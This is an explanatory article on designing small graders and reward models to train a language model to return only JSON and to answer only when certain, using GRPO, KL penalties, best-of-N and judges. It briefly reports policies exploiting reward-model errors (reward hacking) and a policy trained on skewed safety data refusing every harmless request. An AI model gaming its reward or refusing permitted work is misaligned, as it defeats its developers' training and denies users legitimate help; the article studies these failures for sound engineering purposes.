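# Small reward models for single constraints on a language model: JSON-only output and answering only when certain

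## What a reward model does and what the two rules ask for

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution computed from all the preceding text. Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further so that its responses suit a purpose. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a separate component gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. A reward model is a second trained model that supplies this number. It usually represents human preferences in general and combines helpfulness, accuracy, tone and length into one score.

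Many developers want something narrower. If a program will read the output, the output must be valid JSON, with no greeting before it and no comment after. JSON is a plain-text format that writes data as named fields inside curly brackets. If a wrong answer costs money, the model should answer only when it is certain. A developer could build a small grader for either rule and use its score to train the model. Checking the two rules requires very different things, even though they look similar in a prompt.

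Suppose an assistant in an accounts department reads a supplier's email and must return only a JSON object with two fields, `invoice_total` and `due_date`, without stating any value it is unsure of. The email reads, "The March delivery comes to €1,840. Payment terms as usual." It gives the total but not the due date, so an assistant that fills in a date is guessing. The right response is `{"invoice_total": 1840, "due_date": null}`, where `null` marks an empty field. A sentence such as "I couldn't find a due date" would be honest but would break the JSON rule, so the assistant has to abstain inside the object.

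### How a score changes the policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and a grader is whatever turns its response into a score. In each training step, the policy writes several responses to one email and the grader scores each of them. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored well, lowers it for those that scored badly, and moves on to other emails. No one shows the policy a correct response, so training can only strengthen what the policy already produces occasionally, and a JSON grader gives it nothing to strengthen if the policy never returns bare JSON.

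What counts as scoring well depends on the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), with which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its reasoning models, compares each response with the others to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. An older method, PPO, trains an extra model to estimate what score to expect; GRPO uses the group mean instead.

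Suppose the policy writes four responses to the email about the March delivery, and the grader gives 1 if the whole response parses as a JSON object and 0 otherwise. The first response is a bare object. The second has the same object after the words "Here is the JSON:", the third wraps it in the backticks that chat programs use to display code, and the fourth is an English sentence. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The bare object gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The bare object would get +1.73 even if its due date were made up, because the grader checks only whether the response parses.

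The advantages depend only on how the scores compare within the group, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change them. If all four responses pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the email contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) extends this warning to groups in which most responses get the same score, regardless of how many are wrong. The warning holds for the majority, whose advantages are small, but hardly for a single response with a different score. If fifteen responses pass and one fails in a group of sixteen, the size used in *DeepSeek-R1*, each pass gets +0.26 and the failure gets −3.87.

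### The KL anchor

A score for one rule leaves out nearly everything else that made the starting model useful, and training will sacrifice those qualities if that raises the score. The standard protection is the KL anchor, a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-probability the policy now gives a response minus the log-probability the starting model gave it. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows large when the policy favours text that the starting model would almost never write. Training maximises the score minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training without enough control can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special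 characters.

Lambert also derives the policy that would maximise this objective exactly. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. With a grader that gives only 0 or 1, every passing response gets the same multiplier, $e^{1/\beta}$, so passing responses keep their proportions to one another. This matters for the invoice assistant. The empty object `{}` is valid JSON, and a bare parser scores it as highly as a full answer. If the starting model writes `{}` a hundred times less often than a filled-in object, the exact optimum preserves that ratio. Real training only approximates the optimum, though, and a small $\beta$ protects the ratio weakly, since straying from it costs little.

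In practice, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is often weak or absent. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a $\beta$ of 0.001, and its developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course that the recipes for GLM-5 and for Moonshot AI's Kimi models have no such penalty. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they dropped it. His general explanation is that rewards from a verification function are much less prone to over-optimisation than trained reward models. That argument seems weaker for a single format rule. A verification function for a maths problem tests whether the policy solved it, whereas a JSON parser tests only a small part of what the accounts department needs, so something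 else has to protect the rest.

Lambert reports that Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty, and that the loss of earlier skills closely tracked the drift in KL divergence ($R^2 = 0.96$).

### Keeping the best of several responses

A grader is useful even if the language model is never trained on its scores. The application can sample several responses to the same email, score them all and return the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, doesn't change the model, so it also works for a model that a company can reach only through a paid interface. If the assistant returns bare JSON a quarter of the time and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 68% with four samples, 90% with eight and 99% with sixteen. The company pays for the extra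 samples on every email.

With a yes/no grader, this means sampling until a response passes. It produces the starting model's passing responses in their original proportions, as does the formula for $\pi^*$ as $\beta$ approaches zero. Drawing more samples after one has passed doesn't make the result worse.

A graded score that can be wrong works less well. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, took 1,319 grade-school maths problems, stored 512 responses to each from three language models, and selected the response that a trained reward model scored highest. As N, the number of responses compared, grew, the selected response's score kept rising, while the share of correct answers could peak and then fall. More draws make it more likely that a response scores high only because the reward model is wrong about it. To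 choose N cautiously, they estimate real performance at each value, take the N with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement, and use a single sample if no bound is above zero.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that, under minimal conditions, properly tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate, a measure based on comparing responses in pairs. I doubt the two results conflict, since "properly tuned" implies that N matters. In any case, accuracy is the relevant measure for an invoice total.

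Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, a method known as rejection sampling. Lambert suggests fine-tuning a second copy on randomly chosen responses as a control, which would suit any new grader. If the first model doesn't perform better than the second, the grader or the samples aren't providing a useful signal.

### Checkers, reward models and judges

Much of what people would call a small reward model for JSON is a few lines of code that score a response. Such code is called a checker. *ToolRLA* (2026), a paper on training agents that call software tools, uses a typical one. It gives 1 if the output parses as JSON, has the correct field names and meets a couple of similar conditions, and 0 otherwise. A response that gets 0 can't earn positive reinforcement from any other part of the reward. A checker takes almost no compute to run and always gives the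 same response the same score.

A reward model in the strict sense learns from examples how to score responses. In the common design, which Lambert describes, developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces one number, then train it on pairs of responses in which someone preferred one to the other. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected response and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Other reward models are trained on single responses with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe".

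A judge is a general language model prompted to grade responses. It isn't trained specifically for grading, so changing the rule means editing the prompt. Lambert reports that judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks for graders.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a project that used both coded checks and trained reward models. Code checked the answers to maths and programming problems and checked that the reasoning was between the required tags. The developers trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses. They didn't use trained reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models' errors (reward hacking) during large-scale training. For the same reason, they used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps.

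### Why a grader for one rule is attractive

A general preference score is hard to interpret. The training formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of −14.5, an example from *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. If the invoice assistant's score drops, we can't tell from the number whether the brackets or the total went wrong. The preferences behind the score also reflect different motives. Wang and colleagues point out that the top-voted comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the correct one. When a grader answers a single yes/no question, anyone can look up what a failure means.

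It may also need far less human labelling. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI broke a policy on refusals into yes/no statements, such as "contains a short apology", which a judge assessed one at a time. They labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the judge's prompts, whereas Sparrow, an earlier system with explicit rules, used more than 14,000 annotated conversations. Separate statements are also easier to correct. Some of OpenAI's annotators preferred responses with a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. Fixing such a fault in preference data often means labelling again, but a developer using separate statements can rewrite the one that is wrong.

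The method of Mu and colleagues scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety preferences. A model trained only for helpfulness already scored 95.8, so the method improved on it by only 1.3 points.

A reward model for a single rule has a narrow job, but the model may not itself be small. Mu and colleagues' largest judge assessed the statements with 93.6% accuracy and their smallest with 43.8%, which is worse than random guessing would do on a balanced set. Small models trained for the purpose may do better. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) reports graders of 400 million parameters that compete with models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety preferences. They were weaker on conversation, and the attempt to merge the specialized graders into one good generalist failed, though that hardly matters to a developer with a single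 rule.

### What each rule asks for

"Return only JSON" is a rule about the response's text, so a checker needs only the response and perhaps a list of permitted fields, not the email. A developer can therefore check a large number of responses without knowing the correct totals. However, an object with implausible values, such as a total of €9,999,999 and a due date in 1970, also passes.

But a single response can't show whether an assistant followed the rule "answer only when certain". Suppose two assistants read the email about the March delivery and both return 30 April as the due date, which happens to be right. One had the supplier's contract, including the payment terms, in its prompt. The other guessed the end of the next month because many invoices fall due then. Their responses are identical, but only the assistant with the contract followed the rule. The two differ in how reliably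 they get such emails right.

So whether a response follows the rule depends on both the facts and the policy's reliability. A file of correct answers supplies only the facts, so a grader that compares responses with it will still reward a lucky guess and punish a well-founded answer that turned out wrong. Reliability can be measured only over many similar emails, and it changes during training. As the policy gets better at reading invoices, it should start answering in cases where it previously should have abstained, so labels from before training become outdated.

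The rule about answering only when certain also requires someone to decide how much confidence is enough. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a practitioner's account of extracting fields from military press releases, frames this decision as whether it is worse to miss a field or to invent one. If inventing is worse, the reward should punish a false value more than a blank, and the size of that difference sets the confidence level above which answering has a higher expected reward than leaving the field blank.

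Code can still do part of the checking. A program can test whether 1840 appears in the email, which would catch an invented total. But supplier emails often contain several amounts (the net price, the tax, an unpaid balance from February), and an assistant that picked one at random would pass the test.

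## Turning one rule into a grader

A program that searches the supplier's email for 1840 is a weak grader for the rule against uncertain values. To get a better one, a developer can write more code, train a model on examples, or prompt a judge. These options differ in the inputs they need, what they cost and how they fail.

### Program code

A checker takes the response, and sometimes the prompt or a correct answer, and returns 0, 1 or something in between. For its reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* adds the accuracy and format scores with equal weight. Code was enough to grade these tasks. The policy had to put the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. For programming problems, a compiler could run the policy's code against prepared test cases.

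The same project also used a checker for a single rule of style. The policy's reasoning mixed English and Chinese, so the developers added a reward for keeping to one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

The count covers the reasoning that precedes the answer. If the target is English and 30 of 200 words are Chinese, the score is 0.85. This reward slightly lowered the policy's performance, but the developers kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. The formula lowers the score for a Chinese company name in an English sentence, which few readers would mind. Checkers typically go wrong in this way, by counting something that usually matches the rule and repeating the same mistake whenever it doesn't.

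Building a checker mostly takes programmer time, and for JSON, parsers and schema validators already exist. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote code to check whether a text reads like a Chinese court judgment, which sounds much harder to measure. They used 1,000 real judgments to measure how often legal terms, emotive words and conjunctions occur, sentence length (64.7 characters on average, with a standard deviation of 45.3) and which short word sequences recur. A response loses points in proportion to its average distance from these figures.

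The code picked the genuine text over the model-written text in 79% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It doesn't test whether the text makes sense. A policy trained against this score could raise it by lengthening its sentences towards 65 characters.

### Models trained on examples

When a rule depends on meaning, a developer can collect examples of responses that follow it and responses that break it, and train a model to tell them apart. DeepMind did this in 2022 for Sparrow, an agent that holds conversations and answers questions. It divided good dialogue into plain-language rules and asked raters about each one separately. It then used those ratings to train a reward model that predicts rule violations, separate from its reward model for general preferences. The violation model takes the rule as part of its input, so it can grade many rules. When people deliberately tried to make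 Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

The formula for learning from preference pairs, $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, is called the Bradley–Terry loss, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response's score, $r_c$, is two points above the rejected response's score, $r_r$, and 2.13 when it is two points below. Training therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

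Pairs suit a single rule badly. If both responses break the rule, the rater still has to pick a winner, and because only the difference matters, no particular score separates passing from failing. A yes/no classifier avoids both problems. Each response gets a label $z$, which is 1 if it keeps the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and training minimises

$$-\left[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\right], \qquad p = \sigma(r)$$

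where $r$ is the model's score and $p$ the probability that the response keeps the rule. A score of 2 gives $p = 0.88$. The loss is then 0.13 if the response does keep the rule and 2.13 if it doesn't, the same figures as before, because the classifier in effect compares each response with a fixed zero instead of with another response. A developer can read $p$ directly and choose a cut-off.

*DeepSeek-R1* used the pairwise loss for helpfulness and the classifier for safety. Instead of human raters, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the two responses in each helpfulness pair four times, with their order shuffled because judges can favour whichever comes first. The developers averaged the four verdicts and discarded pairs whose scores differed by one point or less. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses at similar lengths overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to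 favour long ones. The reward model was large, with the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1.

A trained grader's typical errors come from gaps in its examples. Mu and colleagues found such a gap while building the human-feedback baseline for their own method. Annotators rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7, and a reward model was trained on the ratings. The first policy trained against that reward model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the data came with a refusal marked as a bad response, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers.

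The safety examples that caused this made up 1% of the reward model's data. The team added bad refusals to the harmless prompts and trained again. An invoice grader could fail the same way if every blank due date in its examples was correct. It might reward a blank even when the email states the date.

### How small the trained model can be

The specialized models in *Tiny Reward Models* have 150 or 400 million parameters and cover conversation, reasoning and safety. They are encoders, language models that process text in both directions at once, whereas text generators process it only from left to right. The prompt shows two numbered responses and ends with an unfinished sentence about which is better, and the model fills in the number. This worked better than the usual method of adding an output layer that classifies the text.

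The following figures are percentages of pairs in which the grader picked the better response, on a benchmark called RewardBench.

| Grader | Conversation | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million parameters each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One model for everything, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists, 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
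| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The 150-million-parameter specialists did better overall than the single 400-million-parameter model, so specialising mattered more than size. Further training on conversational data raised the larger conversation specialist's score to 83.9.

The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model favors the small models, as the paper acknowledges, because they see both responses together, while the official benchmark has graders score each response alone. Judging responses in pairs would also be awkward for GRPO. An ordinary reward model would give sixteen responses one score each, but comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons. For a yes/no rule, a developer would probably have to retrain one of the small models on single responses, and the paper gives no accuracy for that case.

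A system with several specialist graders also needs a way to choose between them. In *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained another small model, the router, to pick a grader for each prompt. Their RODOS version has a separate, complete reward model for each of five datasets. Their ARLISS version uses one base model for all five and switches between adapters, which are small sets of added parameters.

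A single reward model with 435 million parameters reached an average accuracy of 69.7%. RODOS reached 70.0% with 1,110 million parameters in total, and ARLISS reached 69.8% with 197 million. Namgoong and colleagues treat differences below two percentage points as statistically similar, so splitting the grader did not demonstrably improve accuracy. Two of the datasets could hardly have shown an improvement, because every method scored about 50% on one, which is chance level, and above 99% on the other.

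One pass through the training data took 17,392 seconds for the single large model and 7,067 for ARLISS. A single model on the smaller base, with a router built in, needed only 5,010 seconds, so the division into specialists doesn't explain the saving. A stronger argument for adapters is that a developer who adds a rule can train one more adapter and leave the others alone. If the applicable rule is already known, as it would be for the invoice assistant, the application doesn't need the router. However, switching adapters makes ARLISS slower to use than RODOS.

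### From written rules to trained specialists

Cai and colleagues combined all the methods described so far. They wrote scoring rules for style, for the elements of a legal answer (parties, facts, statutes and decision) and for its chain of reasoning. Code graded the style, a judge graded the elements, and either code or a judge graded the reasoning, depending on the task. They used the scores to label pairs of responses, then trained a separate eight-billion-parameter reward model for each dimension with the Bradley–Terry loss.

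They added the extra step because the written rules often gave the same score to responses of different quality. When every response in a group gets the same score, the group gives GRPO no training signal. A trained model returns a continuous score, so it can separate such responses.

They also tried to merge the three specialists into one model by adding all three sets of parameter changes to the common starting model. The style figures in the table show how often the grader picked the genuine text. The other columns show the quality of the answers it selected from five candidates, on each benchmark's own scale.

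| Grader | Style | Elements | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grader (random choice or average candidate) | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Written scoring rules | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Specialist reward model | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| Merged reward model | 69.8 | 65.8 | 46.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen, a general reward model | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |

Merging lowered the style score by twelve points, and the merged model scored lower than the written rules on two of the three dimensions. This happened even though the parameter changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.03, which might have suggested little interference. Together with the failed merger in *Tiny Reward Models*, this is a fairly good reason to keep graders for different rules separate. The general reward model did better than expected for a model not specialized in Chinese law. It beat the specialist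 on elements and nearly matched it on reasoning, although the specialists were trained on much less data.

Cai and colleagues then trained policies with GRPO, once against each specialist and once against a reward computed by code. The fine-tuned model they started from scored 60.6 on elements. Training with the specialist raised this to 66.7, while training with the code reward raised it to only 60.9. On reasoning, the score rose from 56.0 to 56.4 with the specialist and fell to 55.3 with the code reward. The code reward did better on predicting the right statute, which code can check directly, scoring 80.5 against the specialist's 78.6.

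The code in this comparison checked only the final answer or, for style, how many words the response shared with a reference text. It didn't apply the written rules the specialists had learned from. The experiment therefore supports grading more than the final answer, but it didn't test whether training a model on the rules works better than using the rules directly as the reward.

### A prompted judge, step by step

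A judge model takes the prompt, the response and a written statement of the rule as input, and returns a verdict or a probability. Because its input includes the email, it can detect that "Payment terms as usual" gives no date, which a text search can't do.

Mu and colleagues' Rule-Based Rewards method is a detailed example. They started from a policy document that sorts requests into those to refuse briefly, those to decline with sympathy (such as requests for methods of self-harm) and those to fulfil. They turned it into yes/no statements because judges were more accurate on narrow questions than when they applied the whole document at once.

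For each statement, the prompt gives the judge a few worked examples and tells it to answer only yes or no. The method records the probability of "yes", so a doubtful case might count as 0.6. It also multiplies the probabilities of related statements to get the probability of a broader class, such as an ideal refusal. A weighted sum of all these numbers, $\phi_i$, then joins the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness:

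$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

To find the weights $w_i$, the team had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The document already implies their order, so nobody had to rank them by hand. For every pair in which response $a$ should rank above response $b$, fitting minimises

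$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\right)$$

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives the forbidden response 3 points and the ideal refusal 1. The weighted sum must then be at least 3 points higher for the refusal. There are only about twenty weights for each type of request, so the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. Weights the team set by hand generally led to more refusals of harmless requests.

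Before any reinforcement learning, the team could check on held-out examples how often the total score ranked a worse response above the ideal one. The helpfulness model alone didn't separate ideal refusals from forbidden content at all, but adding the weighted sum ranked the refusals higher. This test takes far less compute than a failed training run, and any developer with a handful of labelled responses can run it on a new grader.

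In the human evaluation, 97.3% of the trained policy's responses were free of forbidden content, and it avoided refusing 97.0% of harmless requests. In the corrected version, the policy trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7%. The trained policy's higher combined score reported earlier, 97.1 against 91.7, therefore comes entirely from fewer needless refusals, and it gave slightly more unsafe responses. The evaluators were members of the research team but didn't know which model had written each response. An automated evaluation found a smaller lead, 94.4 to 91.1, but it reused the judge's yes/no statements and so may have repeated some of the judge's errors.

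The method needs less labelling but more computing power. The judge with 93.6% accuracy was comparable in size to GPT-4, while one trained with about 0.5% of its computing power reached 74.8%. When Mu and colleagues trained policies against smaller judges, safety stayed about the same, but the policies refused harmless requests more often. Each response also needs roughly fifteen verdicts, which would mean about 7,700 per training step at *DeepSeek-R1*'s batch size of 512 responses. A single rule might need only one or two statements, which would make a large judge much more practical.

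### The dispute over trained graders

*DeepSeek-R1* avoids trained reward models for reasoning tasks because they are prone to reward hacking and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process. The two reasons are connected, since a trained grader needs retraining once the policy has found its weaknesses, while a JSON parser doesn't need retraining for this reason.

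Many rules can't be written as code. *DeepSeek-Inspired Exploration of RL-based LLMs and Synergy with Wireless Networks* (2025), a survey, calls the difficulty of defining reward rules for particular domains a significant obstacle to copying DeepSeek's approach. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek could use trained reward models for helpfulness and safety only because earlier stages had made the policy's reasoning solid. DeepSeek's developers still kept training with these models short because they feared reward hacking, so a better starting policy evidently didn't remove the danger.

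The evidence needed to settle this is missing for small graders. *Tiny Reward Models* and Namgoong and colleagues report accuracy on stored pairs but don't train a policy against their graders. A policy in training keeps producing responses that aren't in the stored pairs and repeats whatever scores well, so a grader that is right on 90% of stored pairs may be wrong on most of the responses it ends up rewarding. Cai and colleagues trained policies and saw gains, but their graders had eight billion parameters.

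Where code can check the rule exactly, as with valid JSON, a trained grader can only add errors and computation. Where the rule depends on meaning, the developer needs a trained model or a judge, and should have people regularly read the highest-scoring responses. DeepSeek's objection applies to a judge too, since it is also a neural network with weaknesses that a policy can learn to exploit.

A poor grader can also harm behavior that its rule doesn't cover. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on models that handle text and images, describes joint training on many skills, from science problems to operating graphical interfaces, with separate reward systems for different domains. The models' developers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University found that even a slight weakness in the reward for one skill could make the whole training run collapse. This risk applies to graders written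 as code as much as to trained ones.

Unit tests are an easy precaution. Each one is a small program that gives the grader a response whose correct score is known and reports an error if the grader returns any other score. For the invoice assistant, the bare object with a blank due date should pass, the same object after "Here is the JSON:" should fail, and an object with an invented date should also fail. A plain JSON parser would pass the object with the invented date, so the rule about uncertain values needs its own grader.

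### Hosted graders

OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered graders that developers didn't have to run themselves. These graders could check for an exact string match, measure text similarity, run the developer's own Python function, or have a language model return a score or label. A "multigrader" combined several graders with a formula, such as a Python check for JSON and a judge's score for content. OpenAI has since deprecated these graders. A rule written as a Python function or a judge prompt is fairly easy to move to another training system, but a new judge model may apply the same prompt differently and needs to be tested again.

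## Scoring JSON-only output

A Python check for "Return only valid JSON" is easy to write, but the instruction combines four demands, and many graders check only some of them. The object must parse, the response must contain nothing else, the object must fit the schema (a formal description of its fields and their permitted types and values), and the values must be correct.

### Four checks on five responses

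Output parses if it follows JSON's grammar, which requires closed brackets, commas between fields, and a backslash before any quotation mark inside a string. Python's `json.loads` function either returns the data or raises an error. It also accepts a lone number or a whole sentence in quotation marks because both are valid JSON, so the grader has to confirm that the result is an object.

Many graders first extract the object from the response, for example by taking everything from the first curly bracket to the last, so a greeting or a code fence (the backticks around the object) doesn't affect the score. Running `json.loads` on the whole response catches these additions, because any text around the object makes parsing fail.

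A validator such as Python's `jsonschema` library checks whether the object fits the schema. The invoice schema might define `invoice_total` as a number and `due_date` as a date or `null`. By default, JSON Schema permits extra fields and treats every field as optional, so the empty object `{}` passes unless the developer lists the fields as required.

Checking the values requires a correct answer for every email, which the other checks don't need. The developer also has to decide which values count as equal, for example whether "30 April 2026" matches "2026-04-30".

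Suppose the supplier sends a more helpful message this time: "The March delivery comes to €1,840, payable by 30 April 2026." The table scores five responses. The code extracts the object from each response before running the parsing, schema and value checks on it.

| Response | Parses | Nothing around it | Fits the schema | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{"invoice_total": 1840, "due_date": "2026-04-30"}` | yes | yes | yes | 2 of 2 |
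| The same object in a code fence, after "Here is the invoice:" | yes | no | yes | 2 of 2 |
| `{}` | yes | yes | no | 0 of 2 |
| `{"invoice_total": 1840, "due_date": "2026-04-15"}` | yes | yes | yes | 1 of 2 |
| `{"invoice_total": 1840, "due_date": null}` | yes | yes | yes | 1 of 2 |

A grader that only extracts and parses the JSON gives all five responses full marks. Parsing the whole response rejects the greeting and the fence but accepts `{}`. Checking the schema rejects `{}` but accepts the invented date. Comparing values catches the invented date but gives it the same score as the blank. The accounts department would surely prefer the blank, which a clerk can fill in, to a false date that looks like any other.

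With the original email, which said only "Payment terms as usual", the response with `null` becomes the only fully correct one, if the schema permits `null`. The other three columns stay the same.

### Valid objects with wrong values

Recent models often produce the right structure with the wrong content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 5,000 questions about Wikipedia text, each with a schema and a checked answer. GPT-5.4 returned an object that fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were correct, and only 48.6% of its objects had every value correct. GLM-4.7 had the highest share of correct values, at 83.0%. On meeting transcripts, most models still fitted the schema at least 80% of the time, but the best model got only 23.7% of the values right. One transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35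 years, and a model returned "25 to 35", an error that no schema validator would catch.

The scoring is strict, so these figures overstate the errors somewhat. "United States" counts as wrong where the answer is "American", as do correct list items in the wrong order. With credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's score on the Wikipedia questions rises to 88.7%. The researchers work for a company that entered its own model, but the gap between structure and values appears in all 21 models.

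Models fail even on structure when the schema is very large. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from PDF files, includes a 369-field schema for financial reports, and none of the leading models tested produced a valid object for it. In another of its domains, 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed the content test.

### When an all-or-nothing score teaches nothing

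Suppose a model handles each of 369 fields acceptably 98% of the time, and errors in different fields are independent. The whole object then passes with probability $0.98^{369}$, or about 0.06%. In a group of sixteen responses, all sixteen fail 99% of the time. Such a group gives GRPO no learning signal, though some responses came much closer to passing than others. Even at 99% per field, two-thirds of the groups would contain no pass.

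Partial credit lets the algorithm compare failed outputs. *SVGFaith* (2026), a study of drawings generated from text, trains a model with a reward that sorts outputs into seven tiers. The tiers, from worst to best, are an output cut off without a usable result, one that lacks its final block, JSON that doesn't parse, a schema violation, a violation of stricter rules, a graph that covers too little, and a fully valid graph. An output in a higher tier always ranks above one in a lower tier. Structural quality, repetition and length decide the order within a tier, so eight failed responses to one prompt can still get different scores.

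A finer score can also measure how much of the schema the object covers. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives a full bonus when an object's field names match the expected ones exactly. Otherwise it uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of names that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. For the invoice, `{}` would get 0, an object with only `invoice_total` would get 1/2, and one with both expected fields plus an unwanted `currency` would get 2/3. The paper notes that rewards of this kind can't distinguish values grounded in the prompt from generic filler, so it adds a content judge instructed to ignore formatting.

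Partial credit can also stop a policy from learning the harder part of the rule. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why with a simplified model in which each response $y$ has its own parameter. Training changes that parameter at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy has only three possible responses to an invoice email. It returns valid JSON with a wrong date half the time, for a reward of 0.5, and the fully correct object 1% of the time, for a reward of 1. Otherwise it returns something useless and earns 0. The average reward is 0.26, so the rate is 0.12 for the wrong date and only 0.007 for the correct object. Training at first pushes the policy mainly towards valid JSON with a wrong date. If only the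 correct object earns a reward, its rate is 0.01 and the rate for the wrong date becomes negative, at −0.005.

Shang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Each prompt had two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only when the response met both. When the starting model met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When it met the two about equally often, either reward tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the starting rates were very unequal but partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

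Before choosing the scores, a developer can therefore measure how often the starting model meets each requirement. If nearly every response already parses but few have the right date, points for parsing add little and may hinder the policy's learning. If fully correct objects almost never appear, an all-or-nothing reward has almost nothing to reinforce. For that case, Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training began with partial credit and later switched to all-or-nothing scoring.

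### Partial credit from a schema validator

In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on schemas that programmers use. They collected 108,528 schema files from GitHub and a public catalogue, then removed those with inaccessible references or faulty syntax. The remaining 40,706 schemas make up SchemaBench, with 36,960 for training and 3,746 for testing. Their definitions are nested about 17 levels deep on average.

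SchemaBench has three main tasks. In the first, the model writes any object that fits a complex schema. The second adds instructions in words, such as a rule for phone numbers or a phrase to encode. In the third, the model copies a string of special characters into one field with the right backslashes, and a single mistake there makes the whole object invalid. The prompts ask for the object directly, without backticks. Code parses each response and validates it against the schema. Apart from the encoded phrases and copied strings, the values can be anything that fits, so a high score doesn't show that a model would read an invoice correctly.

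Reinforcement learning needs only the schema and a validator for these tasks, because the model generates the examples during training. Supervised fine-tuning, the more obvious method, trains the model to reproduce example objects, but Lu and colleagues couldn't produce enough valid ones for the complex schemas, either with automatic generators or by prompting models.

In each training step the policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt. A validator and a trained reward model both score every response. For each of the two scores, the advantage of response $i$ is its score minus the average of the others:

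$$A_i = r(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r(y_j)$$

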